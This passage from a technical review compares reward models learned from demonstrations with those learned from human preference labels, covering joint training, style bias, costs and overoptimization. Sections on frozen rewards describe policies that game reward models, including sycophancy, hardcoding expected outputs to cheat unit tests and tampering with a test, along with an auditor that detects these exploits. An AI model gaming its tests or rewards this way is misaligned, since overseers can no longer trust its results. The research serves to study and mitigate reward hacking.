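where d is the winner's lead over the loser in score. Training alternates between the policy and the reward model as in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, except that the reward model also learns to score the labeled winners above the labeled losers.

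Each round pairs the demonstrations with new answers from the policy, but the labeled pairs stay the same unless people judge more answers. If the policy starts to write in ways that nobody has judged, only the demonstrations can correct the reward.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the October 2026 overview that several of AIHF's developers co-wrote, treats the two terms as versions of one idea. A demonstration records a choice of one answer from all possible answers, while a preference label records a choice between two. If only two answers are possible, the terms can be identical.

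### What separate stages leave out

The standard pipeline trains the policy on demonstrations and the reward model on preference labels. Li and colleagues object that this underuses the data, because the reward model learns nothing from the demonstrations. They also object that the policy can come to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

A small example shows the possible benefit of pooling the data. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, the reference policy produces each half the time, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. If A's reward is g higher than B's, the best policy produces A with probability σ(g). The Bradley–Terry model gives the same probability that a labeler prefers A, so a demonstration of A and a label in favour of A are equally good evidence, and the joint fit adds their counts. With 80 A's among 100 demonstrations and 6 wins for A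 among 10 labels, the estimate of σ(g) is 86 out of 110, or 78%. If A had won 9 of the 10 labels, it would be 81%.

The policy varies more when SFT and reinforcement learning are separate stages. SFT brings the policy to 80% A, or odds of 4 to 1, and reinforcement learning then multiplies those odds by the odds from the labels. If A wins six of ten comparisons, the final odds are 6 to 1, or 86%. If it wins nine, they are 36 to 1, or 97%. Chance variation in ten labels can therefore move the staged policy by almost 12 points, but the joint policy by less than 3.

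Because the objective uses averages, one demonstration counts as much as one label in this example only when w = 10. At w = 1, the ten labels together would count as much as the hundred demonstrations, and six wins among the labels would lower the estimate to 70%.

The example assumes that the reference policy writes both answers equally often. The overview's derivation matches the two losses only under that condition, which no real language model meets. Suppose demonstrators write A 80% of the time and labelers prefer it 80% of the time, but the reference policy writes it 20% of the time. The demonstrations then imply a reward gap of 2.77, and the labels imply a gap of 1.39. Fitting both with equal weights gives a gap of about 2.22. At that value, the policy writes A 70% of the time, and the reward model predicts that labelers prefer A 90% of the time. Both figures should be 80%, so the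 joint objective can misfit both kinds of data even when demonstrators and labelers have the same taste.

The people who write demonstrations and the people who compare responses may also have different tastes, so a reward model trained on both kinds of data can learn the demonstrators' habits. A staged pipeline trains the reward model only on comparisons, which uses less of the data but keeps the model from learning those habits from the demonstrations.

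### Results when labels are few

In *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (ICLR 2025), Li and colleagues report that their method, AIHF, beat existing methods by large margins, especially when there was much more of one kind of data than the other. This fits the counting example, where pooling helps most if one source is small and noisy. But a better policy doesn't show that the reward model learned to judge quality.

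*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) separated what demonstrations do for the policy from what they do for the reward model. Its agents learned to play nine video games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. In most runs the annotator was a program that used the game's real score. An expert's demonstrations trained the policy. In some runs they also trained the reward model, through automatic labels that ranked clips of the expert above clips of the untrained agent.

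That agent had already imitated the expert before it produced the clips, so "untrained" is not quite accurate. The automatic labels thus resemble pairs of demonstrations and SFT answers.

Demonstrations and labels together beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Q\*bert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores, labels alone led to no progress.

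The automatic labels had a more mixed effect. They helped in three games that require much exploration, including Private Eye, where the annotator's labels did serious harm without the automatic ones. In most other games they made no significant difference, and in Breakout they lowered the score because the expert hadn't tunnelled behind the wall of bricks, which is the best tactic. Much of the benefit of demonstrations therefore came through the policy, as it does in the standard pipeline.

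Ibarz and colleagues also gave the automatic labels less influence as training went on. With the largest labeling budget, the reward model started with 500 labels from the annotator and 1,000 automatic ones. By the end it had 6,800 from the annotator and the same 1,000 automatic ones, so the automatic share fell from two-thirds to 13%. AIHF with a fixed w has no such built-in decline.

Continued labeling also let the annotator mark behaviour that exploited the reward model as bad soon after it appeared. When the team instead froze successful reward models and trained new agents against them, the agents in three games found ways to raise the learned reward while their real scores collapsed. AIHF's demonstration pairs can also mark some of this behaviour as bad, but only if the demonstrations happen to rule it out.

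### A Bayesian method for either kind of data

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also uses both demonstrations and preference labels, but its method, AVA, has a separate objective for each, and the developer uses the one that fits the dataset. AVA gives a reward to every token instead of one score to the whole answer. Each reward is a probability distribution with a mean and a standard deviation, so the model also represents how uncertain the reward is.

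The objective for demonstrations has three parts. The first makes the demonstrated tokens more probable, as SFT does. The second keeps the distribution of rewards close to a prior, a distribution chosen before training. The third uses Q-values, which estimate the total reward still to come after choosing a token. It pushes the reward for a token towards

Q(this token) − γ Q(next token),

where γ discounts later rewards. This ties the reward to the policy, because AVA calculates the Q-values from the policy's token probabilities. The objective for preference labels also makes rejected answers less probable, and a further term raises the final reward of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one.

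Cai and colleagues tested reward models on three sets of human comparisons. They trained the demonstration version only on the answers that people had preferred, then measured how often it gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher score. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on GPT-2.

| Training | Harmless | Helpful | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, on full pairs | 70.0 | 69.4 | 59.3 |
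| AVA, on full pairs | 70.3 | 72.4 | 61.8 |
| AVA, on preferred answers only | 70.5 | 69.8 | 62.1 |

On these figures, a reward model trained without any rejected answers can match one trained on preferences. However, the last row may come from a model that did use the rejected answers. The paper reports six accuracies for the version in that row, three with GPT-2 and three with another model, BART. To two decimal places, five of them match those of a variant that still compares preferred and rejected answers, which two different objectives are unlikely to produce by chance. People had also selected the preferred answers, so they differ from demonstrations that were never compared with alternatives.

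The results for training a policy directly are easier to accept. On general instructions, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, trained with AVA on demonstrations from GPT-4, won 58.1% of comparisons with SFT and lost 34.7%. It won 57.2% and lost 35.9% against DPO trained on pairs built from the same demonstrations, as Sun and van der Schaar propose. On mathematics, it won 47.0% and lost 43.3% against SFT, and it won as often as it lost against DPO.

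### Why joint training can still reward style

A reward model with only two features shows what labels can and can't correct. Let

r = a × style + b × correctness,

where style is 1 for an answer in the demonstrator's style and 0 for a plain one, and correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose every demonstration has both features and the policy's answers to the same prompts have neither. The score gap in each demonstration pair is then a + b. These pairs can't distinguish a reward with a = 1 and b = 3 from one with a = 3 and b = 1. Since the demonstration always wins, the Bradley–Terry loss also keeps falling as the sum grows.

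We can also add preference labels on pairs of answers by a single author, where both answers have the same style but only one is correct. The style terms cancel, so the difference in reward is b. If labelers choose the correct answer 75% of the time, the best value is b = ln 3, about 1.10.

With b held near 1.10, the loss on the demonstration pairs can fall further only if a rises. When a reaches 3, a wrong answer in the demonstrator's style scores 1.90 higher than a correct plain answer. The reward model then fits the demonstration pairs almost perfectly and predicts the labels about as well as possible, but a policy trained on it would still learn to favor style over correctness. A smaller w slows the rise of a but doesn't stop it, because lowering a wouldn't reduce the loss on any of the labels.

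Refitting doesn't solve the problem either. Once the policy has adopted the demonstrator's style, both answers in each new pair have it, so *a* cancels there too. The pairs then stop raising *a*, but they don't lower it.

### Which comparisons remove the style bonus

The labels need to include answers that differ in style. The table assumes that labelers care only about correctness.

| Comparison | Score gap | Effect on the reward |
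|---|---|---|
| Demonstration and plain wrong answer | a + b | Raises the sum without limit |
| Correct and wrong answer, same style | b | Sets b to 1.10 |
| Styled and plain answer, equally correct | a | Pulls a towards zero |
| Plain correct and styled wrong answer | b − a | Keeps b 1.10 above a |

Comparisons between equally correct answers are the most direct remedy. Labelers who don't care about style pick the styled answer half the time, so the best-fitting value of a is zero. If a has already reached 3, the reward model predicts that the styled answer will win 95% of these comparisons. Twenty labels would probably be enough to reveal the mistake, since the styled answer would win about 10 comparisons instead of the predicted 19.

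Comparing a plain correct answer with a styled wrong one works less well on its own. It keeps b larger than a, but the demonstration pairs can still raise both together. Adding labels on same-style pairs fixes the value of b, and a then has to be close to zero as well.

Even with the right labels, the demonstration pairs still distort the result. When demonstration pairs, same-style labels and labels on equally correct answers all have equal weight, the joint fit ends at a = 0.42 and b = 1.75. When the demonstration pairs have only a tenth of that weight, it ends at a = 0.09 and b = 1.22. A smaller w therefore helps once some labels provide information about style.

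A developer could make such pairs by rewriting the policy's correct answers in the demonstrator's style and checking that they are still correct. A verifier could label the same-style pairs wherever answers are checkable, much as it determines correctness in VARL. Knowing which features to test is harder, because a neural reward model can use thousands of them and labels on randomly chosen pairs may rarely isolate the harmful one.

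### Demonstrations first, then labels

Instead of using a joint loss, one can train the reward model on demonstrations first and correct it with preference labels afterwards. Suppose the first stage ends with a = 3 and b = 1. If the second stage uses only labels that compare answers in the same style, b rises to 1.10 and a stays at 3. If it also uses labels that compare equally correct answers, a falls to zero, because the demonstration pairs no longer raise it. Sequential training therefore corrects the weight on any feature that the labels test and leaves the other weights unchanged, whereas a joint loss can keep increasing them.

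Features in a real network share parameters, so long training on a few hundred labels could overfit them and erase useful features that the reward model had learned from thousands of demonstrations. The demonstration term in AIHF protects against this forgetting, but it also preserves the bias. POLAR trains sequentially, first learning to recognise authors and then training on human rankings, but it uses far more labels.

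Robotics researchers have studied how to combine the two kinds of data when labels are hard to obtain. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used a reward that is a weighted sum of features, as in the style example. Their method, DemPref, first uses a person's demonstration to estimate how plausible each set of weights is. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements, choosing each pair to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. In the style example, a demonstration with both features would make it equally plausible that a or b is the larger weight. Asking the person to compare a styled wrong answer with a plain correct one would then be useful, because the reply would favour one half of the candidate weights over the other.

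In simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions identified the true weights as accurately as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a task where a robot arm reached for a target. For the robot arm, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of demonstrations in that task.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives a theorem that collecting demonstrations first and then actively chosen comparisons is the most data-efficient order. The theorem covers only the order of collection, so it doesn't imply that a reward model should stop using the demonstrations later. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes the demonstrations as an "informative but imprecise" prior over the reward, and a prior still affects the estimate after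 the labels arrive. DemPref collects the two kinds of data in sequence but uses them jointly, multiplying the probability of the demonstrations by the probability of the labels. A parameter for how reliable the demonstrations are has the same role as w. DemPref also limits the overall size of the weights, which keeps a from growing without bound.

Fifteen people then tried the method on a physical robot arm, which had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the robot trained with comparisons. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't reach for the goal. In several cases its reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer to the robot in one of the test layouts. As in the style example, the reward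 learned from demonstrations weighted two features wrongly against each other, and the error appeared only when those features conflicted.

Palan and colleagues also tested a version in which the person ranks the demonstration alongside two new movements, and the best of the three replaces the demonstration in the next question. In simulation, this helped most when the first demonstration was poor. In the lunar-landing task, 10 of these questions were then about as effective as 20 of the original kind. A developer of language models could similarly include the demonstration among the answers that labelers rank, so that they can correct the assumption that it is always the best.

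## How the cases compare with preference-trained reward models

Few experiments compare the two kinds of reward model directly. Of the eight systems below, only Inverse-RLignment was compared with a preference-trained reward model on choosing among a policy's answers, and that test used small models. DR-IRL was compared with preference-trained reward models only on ranking prepared refusals against ordinary replies. The table omits AIHF, which also trains on preference labels.

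| System | Demonstrator | Negative samples | Reward | Use | Preference-trained reward as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-RLignment (Sun and van der Schaar) | GPT-4, through an SFT policy | Initial model's answers | Frozen | Best-of-N | Yes |
| *From Demonstrations to Rewards* | Preference-trained Pythia model; OpenAI's models | Policy's answers, renewed each round | Refitted | Reinforcement learning; DPO on selected answers | No |
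| SPIN | OpenAI's models | Previous policy's answers | Refitted, implicit in the policy | Policy training | No, but DPO on judged pairs |
| GAD | GPT-5-Chat | Current policy's answers | Refitted | Reinforcement learning | No |
| Persistent negatives (Ma and colleagues) | GPT-5-Chat | Current and recent answers | Refitted | Reinforcement learning | No |
| PARED | GPT-5.1; DeepSeek-V3.2 | Initial and recent answers | Frozen and refitted | Best-of-16; reinforcement learning | No |
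| VARL | People; o4-mini | Current and past answers that passed the verifier | Refitted | Reinforcement learning with a verifier | No |
| DR-IRL | The policy itself | Policy's ordinary answers | Frozen | Reinforcement learning | In a ranking test only |

People wrote the demonstrations in only two of these experiments, VARL's bug fixes and stories.

### What labels and demonstrations cost

According to Lambert's book, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a judgment by a leading language model costs less than a cent. Published prices for human demonstrations are harder to find, but writing a good answer usually takes longer than choosing between two.

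Meta used 27,540 demonstrations and collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. Its team shifted effort from writing demonstrations to comparing answers after noticing that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own. That observation also undermines the assumption that a human demonstration is better than the policy's answer.

If a preference label costs $5 and a demonstration costs $25, a developer with $50,000 can buy 10,000 labels or 2,000 demonstrations. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair has one better answer and labelers make independent mistakes, each labeler is right about 84% of the time. At that rate, about 1,600 of the 10,000 labels would be wrong.

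Pairing each of 2,000 demonstrations with eight of the policy's answers gives 16,000 pairs, and the demonstration is treated as the better answer in every pair. If the demonstrations are better than 95% of the policy's answers, 800 pairs are wrong. If they are better than only 60%, 6,400 are wrong. Labelers' random mistakes also tend to cancel out, whereas every wrong demonstration pair pushes the reward towards the demonstrator's habits. It is therefore better to buy demonstrations when the policy is weak and preference labels when it is strong.

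Demonstrations become more attractive if the reward model must be updated as the policy changes. In Ma and colleagues' re-run of GAD, the discriminator trained on 256 new comparisons at each of 748 steps, about 191,000 in total. At $5 each, human labels for those comparisons would cost almost $1 million, but pairing the existing demonstrations with new answers requires only computing time. Sun and van der Schaar similarly noted in 2024 that preference learning ideally involves consulting annotators throughout training, which can be prohibitively expensive.

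Demonstrations and preference labels are both cheap when language models supply them. Ma and colleagues reused the GAD demonstrations, which are 192,014 answers by GPT-5-Chat. If these averaged 329 tokens, like the teacher's answers on test prompts, writing them would cost about $630 at GPT-5's 2025 launch price of $10 per million output tokens. Having a model judge the same number of pairs would cost less than $1,920 at Lambert's figure of under a cent per pair. Avoiding preference labels therefore saves little money in this case, and the better arguments for using demonstrations are that they can protect privacy and that suitable records may already exist.

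A developer can also divide the budget between demonstrations and preference labels. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reward model fitted only to preference labels is likely to be less accurate than one fitted to both. The $50,000 would buy 1,000 demonstrations and 5,000 labels, and the developer could use some of the labels to test whether the reward model has learned the demonstrator's style.

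### Preference labels hidden in the demonstrations

A preference-trained demonstrator can pass on everything its own reward model knew. Let π_ref be a language model before preference training, and let π* be the best policy for a reward r under a KL penalty of weight β. The formula behind DPO gives

log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

Suppose a developer takes demonstrations from π* and negative samples from π_ref, then fits a new reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Its ideal score is the log density ratio log(π*/π_ref), so it ranks answers to the same prompt exactly as r does. Nobody labels pairs in this second stage, but the ranking still depends on the preference labels used to train r.

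Real cases are more complicated because the demonstrator and the policy are usually different models. The summarization experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* comes close to using the same model for both, with a preference-trained Pythia model as the demonstrator and a smaller Pythia model as the policy. The chatbots that wrote the other chat demonstrations had also learned from human feedback. DR-IRL's policies wrote their own refusals but had already received safety training.

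Some systems add more judgments during training. A full PARED run uses about 160,000 grades from Gemma, and one pass through VARL's story prompts uses about 200,000 verdicts from Gemini. *Right in the Right Way* describes ranking VARL's human stories by Reddit score and keeping the highest, so the stories also reflect readers' preferences.

VARL's bug-fixing experiment comes closest to avoiding preference labels. Programmers wrote the fixes, and unit tests checked the policy's answers. But the policy and the discriminator both started as copies of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, whose developers had used preference training.

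Reusing judgments that someone else has paid for saves money, but it may not be possible in a specialized field where existing chatbots are poor. A developer would have the most reason to learn from experts' records in such a field.

### How good are current preference-trained reward models?

The best preference-trained reward models now learn from far more data than InstructGPT's did. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, released in 2025, were trained on 26 million preference pairs. People checked a smaller set of labels, which then guided language models in labeling and filtering the rest. The 8-billion-parameter version scores about 84% on RewardBench 2, where most items have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would get about 25%.

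That high score doesn't make the top-ranked model safe to optimize against. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that the model can score meaningless text above good answers by GPT-5.

Skywork-Reward-V2 gives each answer a score, as InstructGPT's reward model did. In another design, a language model reads two answers and predicts "A" or "B" for the better one. To score a single answer, the model compares it with a reference answer in both orders and averages the two probabilities that it is better. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained both designs on the same preference data. The scoring design was more accurate on new pairs from the same source, while the comparing design was more accurate on RewardBench, whose pairs came from elsewhere.

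Before it trains on preference labels, the reward model GRAM learns to write two answers to each prompt, without labels showing which is better. When built on Llama 3.1 8B, GRAM was 5.1 points more accurate on RewardBench than an ordinary reward model that compares answers, and 11.0 points more accurate than one that scores them. Unlabeled answers may therefore help train a reward model without assuming that one author always writes the better answer.

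Part of GRAM's gain comes from label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. With d for the winner's lead in score and 10% smoothing, the loss is

loss = −log σ(d) + 0.1d.

The smoothed loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.9, or d ≈ 2.20. The ordinary loss has no such minimum if the demonstration wins every pair, so the reward model can keep widening the gap. Smoothing would limit the gap for demonstration pairs too. But the reward model could still reach 2.20 by recognizing style, so training would still need comparisons that separate style from correctness.

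Preference labels remain noisy, partly because both answers often come from the same model. Sun and van der Schaar point out that such pairs can leave annotators very uncertain. This similarity also prevents a reward model from telling the answers apart by which model wrote them. A developer could get clearer labels by pairing answers from very different models, but the reward model might then learn to recognize which model wrote each answer.

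Researchers have run few of the same tests on demonstration-derived rewards. The reward model in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* averaged 69.8% on the original RewardBench, where Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter version scores about 96%. Their training data and starting models differ too much for this to be a fair comparison of methods. None of the systems in the table appears to have a published RewardBench 2 score or to have been tested with a deliberate search for meaningless text that scores well. A GAD discriminator could be evaluated on RewardBench 2 without further training, since it already scores any prompt and answer.

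### Overoptimization of frozen rewards

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied overoptimization by using a large reward model in place of human judgment. The large model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as true quality.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. The gain in true quality closely followed

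best-of-N: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N. Quality peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. At d = 4, the whole gain has disappeared, even though the smaller reward model's score is still rising.

Larger reward models and more labels allowed greater improvement, but with fewer than about 2,000 labels, the smaller models barely did better than chance. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and did not improve the true quality reached at a given divergence.

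Newer results show that preference-trained rewards still have this problem. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained policies to exploit three common weaknesses. Sycophancy is how often a policy gives in to a user who disagrees with a correct answer. Code gaming is how often it cheats on the unit tests, for instance by hardcoding the expected output. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

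| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Length of summaries, tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a stronger KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

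Ordinary reinforcement learning made the policy much more helpful but almost twice as sycophantic, so an average quality score could look excellent while a particular fault got worse. The stronger KL penalty reduced all three faults but also reduced the gain in helpfulness, as one would expect if it mainly limits how far the policy moves.

The auditor in the last row resembles the discriminators in this field. A policy called the "hacker" learns to earn high scores from a frozen preference-trained reward model. The auditor learns to tell the hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred, using the reward model's internal representation of each answer. It also trains on exploits stored earlier in the process. The preferred answers thus serve as demonstrations, and the stored exploits work much like persistent negatives.

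Beigi and colleagues then freeze the auditor and train a new policy on

reward = r(x, y) × A(x, y)^γ,

where A is the auditor's probability that the answer is genuine and γ sets how strongly it counts. VARL multiplies its two scores for a similar reason. When the VARL team added the scores instead, bug fixing hardly changed, but the policy for the number puzzle could still earn reward by tampering with the test. The auditor's formula also needs positive rewards. If r is −2 and A is 0.1, then with γ = 1 the product is −0.2, so a suspected exploit would earn more than before. Since the Bradley–Terry model leaves the zero point arbitrary, a developer has to set it with care.

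Frozen demonstration-derived rewards fail in a similar way. Answers grew to 2.4 times their SFT length in Beigi and colleagues' summarization test, to 2.6 times in PARED, and to as much as four times the teacher's average in GAD. The tasks and the amount of training differed, so these numbers don't show which kind of reward is more fragile. Answering that would require curves like Gao and colleagues' for demonstration-derived rewards, and apparently nobody has published any.

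### Why a refitted reward is hard to reuse

Refitting the reward model helped in GAD and PARED because exploits soon appeared among the negative samples. But changing those samples also changes what the reward measures, so a saved reward model may be of little use elsewhere.

In the earlier example, the demonstrator writes answer A 80% of the time, and the original policy writes it 20% of the time. Suppose a developer keeps refitting the reward until the policy writes A 75% of the time, then uses the latest reward to train a fresh copy of the original policy. At β = 1, A's share rises only from 20% to 25%. The first reward, fitted to the original policy's answers, would have raised it to 80%. The latest reward has a smaller effect because it was fitted to the remaining gap between 75% and 80%, while the fresh copy starts at 20%.

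A preference-trained reward depends much less on which policy wrote the answers. New labels on the latest policy's answers can correct the reward where it was unreliable without changing what it is supposed to measure. A developer can then use the reward to compare several policies, or to choose answers after training. These uses still work only for answers reasonably similar to the ones people judged.

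Wiliński and colleagues describe PARED's reward as reusable for both selection and training, but their experiments reuse the method rather than the same weights. They fitted two discriminators, one for each audience, to choose among GPT-OSS answers, and fitted separate discriminators to train Qwen and Gemma. They acknowledge that the reward weakens as the policy approaches the demonstrations. A saved PARED reward would be easy to inspect, but nobody has tested how well a refitted one works with a different policy.

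One possible remedy is to store the policy's answers throughout training and fit a final reward model to all of them. If A's average share of the stored answers were 50%, the reward gap would be 1.39, enough to raise A's share under the original policy from 20% to 50% at β = 1. This reward would be better than the last refitted one but worse than the first. The exact two-level method that *From Demonstrations to Rewards* starts from would avoid the problem in theory, because its reward remains a ratio to a fixed reference model, but the practical version loses this guarantee.

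### Selection, frozen rewards and refitted rewards

Best-of-N puts the least optimization pressure on a reward model. Choosing from 16 answers moves a policy by at most 1.8 nats, and the policy isn't trained on the scores, so it can't learn new ways to exploit them. But selection depends entirely on ranking answers from the same policy, and rewards learned from source labels are often weakest at this. Selecting with PARED's reward gave better answers for children but not clearly for adults, and two of Sun and van der Schaar's rewards made selection worse. Preference training has an advantage here because its labels usually compare answers from the same policy.

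Training on a frozen reward is simpler and can use prompts that have no demonstrations, as InstructGPT's training did. DR-IRL also trained successfully on frozen rewards, although its tests could not detect excessive refusals. PARED's frozen reward worked well only when it did not depend on length. Freezing a reward can therefore work, but the developer has to find the reward's weaknesses before the policy exploits them.

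Refitting the reward model protects better against exploits that emerge during training, but it complicates the process. The reward model has to stay in memory and keep learning, and the pairwise loss needs a demonstration for every training prompt. The networks can also interfere with each other's training, as they did in VARL. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability with PARED, perhaps because refitting a few dozen weights is much easier than retraining a neural network.

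*GLARE* (2026) uses a refitted reward to train a language model to forecast how a meeting will continue. The current model's forecasts serve as negative samples, and no separate preference labels are needed. Rewarding resemblance suits this task unusually well because sounding like the people in the meeting is part of what makes a forecast correct. It is much less suitable for advice, where an answer can be better because it differs from what the demonstrator would have written.

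### Can the policy do better than its demonstrator?

A perfectly refitted reward leads the policy back to the demonstrator's behavior, while a frozen reward can push the policy beyond it, which may make the policy better or worse. Sun and van der Schaar's best-of-N policy scored above GPT-4 on harmlessness, and some GAD students scored above GPT-5-Chat. These scores came from golden reward models and GPT-4o, which have their own biases, so the scores don't establish that the students became better assistants in general.

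Reward models trained on preference labels aren't inherently limited to the demonstrator's level. A labeler may recognize a better explanation without being able to write one, and the reward model can then favor it. The policy still has to produce such explanations often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce them. Training can also make the policy worse than it was at the start if labelers or the reward model score agreement as helpfulness, as the rise in sycophancy shows.

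Sun and van der Schaar note in their survey that a learner restricted to recorded behavior struggles to improve on it. A language model can partly escape this restriction by generating answers that nobody demonstrated, but it still needs a way to identify the better ones. T-REX, a 2019 method that their earlier paper cites as a precedent for extrapolation, outperformed its demonstrators in many video games and simulated robot tasks. It used a ranking of the demonstrations to learn what counted as improvement. That ranking is a set of preference labels, though a much smaller one than a chat developer would normally collect.

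VARL got similar guidance from unit tests, which a solution can pass even if no programmer in the training data wrote it. A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations can outperform the demonstrator by making mistakes less often, but the demonstrations don't show whether an unfamiliar answer is an improvement.

### The missing experiments

A fair test would give two teams the same SFT policy and the same budget. One would pay people to write demonstrations, and the other would pay people to compare the policy's own answers. Both would then train reward models from the same starting network. This would remove the mismatch that weakened the preference-trained reward in Sun and van der Schaar's comparison and include the human-written chat demonstrations that current studies lack.

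Best-of-N sampling would show which reward ranks the policy's answers better. Training against frozen copies of both rewards, with people judging answers at several points, would show how soon each one stops being useful. The same experiment should include versions of both that are refitted on new data during training. If only the demonstration-derived reward were refitted, the comparison couldn't separate the benefit of refitting from the benefit of demonstrations.

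A further test could train one reward model on demonstrations from a language model before preference training and another on demonstrations from the same language model afterwards, keeping the prompts, model size and number of answers constant. If the second reward model matched human judgments much better, the preference labels used to train the demonstrator would explain much of its success. Repeating the test with experts' records would show what demonstrations can contribute when they don't come from a chatbot that has already learned the relevant preferences.
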